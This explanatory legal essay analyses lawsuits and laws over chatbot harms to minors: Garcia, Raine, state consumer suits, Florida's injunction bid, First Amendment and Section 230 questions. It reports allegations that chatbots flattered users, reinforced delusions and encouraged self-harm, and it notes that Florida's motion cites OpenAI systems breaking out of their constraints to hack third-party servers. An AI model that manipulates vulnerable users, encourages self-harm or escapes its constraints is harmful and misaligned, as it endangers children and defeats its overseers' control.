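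A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, and the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, under which skipping a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an outside safety layer costs $3 million a year and would prevent one death every two years on average. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, and leaving out the layer would be careless. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of harm from chatbots.

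Consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A state might argue that a company deceived parents by calling its chatbot safe for teenagers. The state would have to show that the claim was misleading, but usually not that the chatbot injured any particular child.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into sexualised and emotionally intense conversations. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where the founders used to work.

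In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what the chatbots did to Sewell.

The company argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product-liability claims. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. For example, they rejected product-liability claims over the content of Dungeons & Dragons books. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

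A federal court in California had taken a similar approach to social media in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains that the court asked whether each feature was more like a physical object or more like free expression. Parental controls and filters are fairly easy to classify, but human mannerisms are much harder because a chatbot has them only through the words it produces. Under Conway's test, a family that sued only over a chatbot's remarks on suicide might well lose, while one that sued over a missing age check would have a product claim.

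The company also denied owing Sewell any duty. Florida law doesn't usually make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide, except in situations such as a hospital's custody of a patient. Conway agreed that the company had no custody of Sewell. But she held that, on the facts alleged, the company owed him a duty because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

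Conway's ruling on Google matters most to companies that supply models to others. The maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially helped to build it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and the computing infrastructure the chatbots ran on. Conway accepted this as a valid claim, but noted that publishing technology that someone else copies would not be enough. The same reasoning could apply to a lab whose model powers another firm's companion app, at least if the lab helped to adapt the model.

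Conway also let Garcia argue that Google knew the product was defective, partly because Google employees had warned about users reading too much into a model's text. A post on Eric Goldman's law blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), objects that the warnings dated from 2021 and that the court could not yet consider anything Google had done since to fix the problem. This is a reasonable objection to the evidence as it stood in May 2025, and at a trial Google could have presented evidence of any fixes.

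The case did not go to trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle it, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The agreements still needed court approval, and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. A settlement doesn't establish fault. This one also meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges may follow or ignore.

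### *Raine* and the suits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. They allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to the family, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but no safeguard ended the conversations. If that is true, the classifier worked, but the company's response to the flags failed, and OpenAI could have changed that response without retraining the model.

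In an amended complaint, the family also alleged that OpenAI weakened its rules in 2024 by instructing the model to continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them. A jury might not see this as careless, since a refusal can leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. The allegation that the chatbot then responded badly is stronger.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, saying that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also accused him of breaking its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. The argument about the terms is the weakest of these, because manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and teenagers can be expected to ignore terms of use.

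No jury appears to have heard the case by early December 2026, and many other suits are also pending. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report in the newsletter Platformer, counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in all these suits remain allegations.

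### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

A family has to prove that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrong, and that the wrong was closely enough connected to the death for the law to hold the company responsible. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke that connection. Conway's ruling on foreseeable risk suggests that some judges will let a jury decide, but she did not need to say what evidence would be enough.

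"Probably" means more likely than not, which is hard to show with statistics. Suppose good research found that a design raised the risk of suicide among its users by half. Two of every three suicides among those users would have happened anyway, so the chance that the design caused any particular one would be about 33%. In general, the chance is (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk with the design divided by the risk without it, so R must exceed 2 for the chance to pass 50%. No study of minors has come close to measuring R, and the trials on adults measured other outcomes, such as loneliness.

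Lawyers therefore depend on evidence about the individual, and chat logs give them far more of it than they have in most cases. The logs might show that a boy was planning to talk to his mother until the chatbot discouraged him. An engineer could also repeatedly rerun the conversation with a proposed safeguard switched on to estimate what the chatbot would have said, but this can't show what the boy would have done next. Cases in which the chatbot encouraged a child will probably be easier to win than those in which it missed a hint, because in the second kind a jury must believe that a better reply would have saved the child.

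### Why the states sue differently

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

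The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

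OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections", citing its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted policies that cover the whole industry. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

States can avoid most of the difficulty of proving causation by suing under consumer-protection law. Iowa doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT killed anyone if it can prove that OpenAI misled parents. Platformer notes that the same approach won $942 million from Meta. Courts often excuse vague boasts, and "safe" can be one, so the states will do better with specific promises. A promise to notify parents about dangerous chats is specific, and outside testers have already reported alerts that never came.

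These suits also show that a state can act without a chatbot law. Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by July 2026, and Arkansas, Arizona, Kansas, Montana, West Virginia and Florida were not among them.

### Could a judge stop a company from building models?

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, report that Uthmeier thinks the company can't properly regulate its own technology. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

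The part about minors is an ordinary, though drastic, request about deployment, while the part about new models is a request to control development. Some of the eight states have made a similar request, to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models' goals are aligned with human values.

No federal statute currently stops a judge from granting such an order. The June version of the Great American AI Act would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" model development but kept laws of general applicability. Florida's consumer-protection statute is a general law because it applies to every business. Under that version, a judge could have used it to impose a restriction that Florida's legislature could not have enacted directly. OpenAI would have argued that the order regulates development regardless of which statute it is based on.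 The Supreme Court gave that argument some support in 2008, when it held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that duties under state injury law can count as state "requirements" that federal law displaces.

Florida's bigger problem is probably that the order it seeks doesn't fit the harm. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that the motion cites harm to minors as well as incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke out of their constraints and hacked third-party servers. The hacking incidents are a reason to worry about new models, but they have little to do with whether OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT, and a judge should tailor an injunction to the violation that the state is likely to prove. Florida's court rules also require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, but "third-party guardrails" could mean an outside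 audit, a filter that another company runs, or a veto over release.

A badly drafted order could also keep teenagers on a less safe version of ChatGPT. A retrained model, even a safer one, is arguably a new model. If OpenAI had to wait months for an approved third party before releasing it, the older version would stay in use unless the judge kept minors off ChatGPT entirely.

Courts have ordered companies to give up trained software. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers settled federal claims that its weight-loss app for children had collected their data without parental consent. A court entered the settlement as an order, which required the company to destroy any algorithms it had derived from that data. But the company had agreed to those terms, and the order concerned particular data. A contested order against building future models would go much further.

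### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

The First Amendment limits how a state may restrict speech, including through lawsuits. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, but its output could be the speech of the company that designed it, or restricting that output could infringe users' right to receive information.

Character Technologies relied on its users' rights. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the think tank AEI, describes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, even where the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway accepted that the company could assert those rights, as a beer seller may assert its customers' rights, but she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its product to video games and social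 media without explaining why words that a model strings together express anything.

She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett asked, without answering, whether a company makes an expressive choice if it hands the decision about what counts as hateful to an AI tool. A concurrence doesn't bind lower courts.

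Critics thought Conway should have gone further. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a miss, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. A separate FIRE article argues that a chatbot's replies are protected through the developer, who made expressive design choices, and through the user, who chose the prompt.

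FIRE's argument is strongest for behaviour that a company chose. If OpenAI trains a chatbot to comfort a boy who says everyone would be better off without him, the reply reflects a human decision about what to say. The argument is weaker for a reply that encourages him to hurt himself, because nobody at the company wanted to say that. Users' right to receive information doesn't depend on anyone's intention, so I expect it to be the main argument in later cases.

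Companies would not be immune even if chatbot replies counted as speech. Two state cases about human speakers suggest that a general ban on encouraging suicide is harder to defend than liability for a death that someone's words are proven to have caused. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on "encouraging" and "advising" suicide because they restricted too much speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, after a trial judge had found that her words caused his death.

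### What *Chiles v. Salazar* decided

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026, by eight votes to one. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy, challenged a state law against "conversion therapy" for minors. The law barred counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support.

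Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, even though the treatment consists of words. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, responded that speech doesn't become conduct because a state calls it treatment. As applied to Chiles, the law allowed one view and banned the opposite one. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and almost never permit it. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter standard, rather than striking the law down themselves (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*).

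Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but added that a law restricting speech on a subject without favouring a view would raise "a different and more difficult question", which they left for future cases. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long regulated medical care even when the care involves speech.

Neither Gorsuch nor Kagan mentioned software in *Chiles*. NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* nevertheless argues that the decision reaches far beyond counselling, because governments can't avoid the First Amendment by relabelling speech. That principle is general, but a company that wants to apply it to a chatbot must first persuade a court that the replies are somebody's protected speech. *Chiles* doesn't help with that, because nobody doubted that a counsellor speaks.

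Illinois's ban on AI therapy is an obvious target. *Chiles* is less useful to challengers than AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* suggested before the decision, when it said the case might provide a roadmap. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people, whatever views they express, and Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. A challenger would have to win on the question that Kagan left open.

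Bans on encouraging self-harm are easier to attack as viewpoint discrimination because they let a chatbot discourage self-harm but not encourage it. A state would reply that it has a compelling interest in keeping children alive and that the ban covers nothing of value to them. That argument could satisfy even the strictest standard if the ban is narrow and applies only to minors. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions would be much harder to justify this way, since most flattery is harmless.

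| Rule | Most relevant law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | Lighter review for factual disclosures in commercial speech | Probably survives |
| Don't claim to be a licensed therapist | No protection for fraud | Survives |
| No AI therapy without a licensed professional | Kagan's open question in *Chiles* | Uncertain |
| Don't encourage a minor to self-harm | Viewpoint rule in *Chiles*, against the state's interest in children's lives | Probably survives if narrow |
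| Don't flatter a minor or offer opinions | Strict review of rules about content | At serious risk |

These are predictions, and they assume that courts treat the replies as speech.

*Chiles* may help families who sue chatbot companies. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice claims, and Gorsuch rejected the comparison because a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury and its cause. Malpractice law therefore leaves more room for speech than a law that punishes a counsellor for stating a view. A family suing a chatbot company must also prove both. Having to prove causation makes these cases hard to win, but it also makes them easier to reconcile with the First Amendment.

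*How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reported in July that litigants had already begun to use the decision in other disputes, so lower courts may soon define its limits.

### Age checks and design duties

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so an age check only incidentally burdens adults' right to see it.

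The decision supports age checks for chatbots that offer sexual roleplay, but gives much less support to age checks for chatbots that offer sympathy or opinions, because minors have a right to receive most speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from them. New York requires an age check before a user can reach any feature it labels "unsafe". Those features include both sexual content and speech such as flattery, so a court could uphold the check for sexual content and reject it for flattery.

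The trade group NetChoice has brought most of the cases on design duties, all of which concern social media and other websites. In 2024, a federal appeals court in California blocked a requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content on their services. The judges thought the requirement made companies act as the state's censors. California's SB 1119 also requires risk assessments, so a challenger would surely cite this ruling. California could answer that SB 1119 concerns the behaviour of a company's own product, while the earlier law made companies judge what other people had posted.

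The same appeals court was more favourable to California in September 2025, when it left in place most of a law restricting personalised feeds for minors. SB 1119's one-hour session limits and disabled notifications look more like that law than like a ban on content, so they are among the legally safer parts of SB 1119.

In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while NetChoice's challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that outcome but wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. Neither the order nor his opinion settled whether the law is constitutional, so supporters of such laws can cite the order and opponents can cite his opinion.

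### Does Section 230 protect text that a company's own model wrote?

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, probably doesn't protect chatbot companies from lawsuits over what their chatbots say, though no federal appeals court appears to have decided the point. The law says that an online service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. For example, if a user posts a harmful message on a forum, the injured person generally can't sue the forum for publishing it.

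The protection covers only information from "another" content provider, and the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a girl asks ChatGPT about not eating, she writes the question, but OpenAI's model composes the answer, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for it. Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

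OpenAI raised Section 230 as one of its defences in *Raine*. A company could argue that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote, whether in its training data or in users' messages. That argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but not when it writes a new reply to a child.

A small firm that rents a model has a better argument for Section 230 protection, because another company's model wrote the reply. But if the firm instructed the model to act as a devoted friend, the firm helped to develop the reply. Midpage's *In re Social Media Adolescent*, a digest of related cases, includes one in which an appeals court held that a website can lose its protection by materially shaping its users' content. It also lists *Lemmon v. Snap*, which allowed a claim over an app's own speed filter. So a firm could face a claim over a missing age check even if Section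 230 protected it from claims over the text.

Companies can't easily use both of their main defences at once, because they would have to say that a chatbot's reply expresses their own choices, to claim First Amendment rights in it, and also that it came from someone else, to claim Section 230 protection. Relying on users' right to receive information avoids this contradiction, which may be another reason Character Technologies chose that argument.

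### Challenges to the chatbot laws themselves

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to any of the new state chatbot laws. A ruling in xAI's suit over Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law would not decide what a chatbot may say to a child.

New York's S9051 may well be the first of these laws to reach a judge, because it is among the strictest and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A challenger could ask for an order blocking the whole law before then, but *Moody* makes such an order hard to get. In that case, the Supreme Court held that anyone challenging a law on its face must consider all its applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. New York's law covers sexual content and encouragement of self-harm as well as flattery, so a company might do better to challenge the flattery rule alone.
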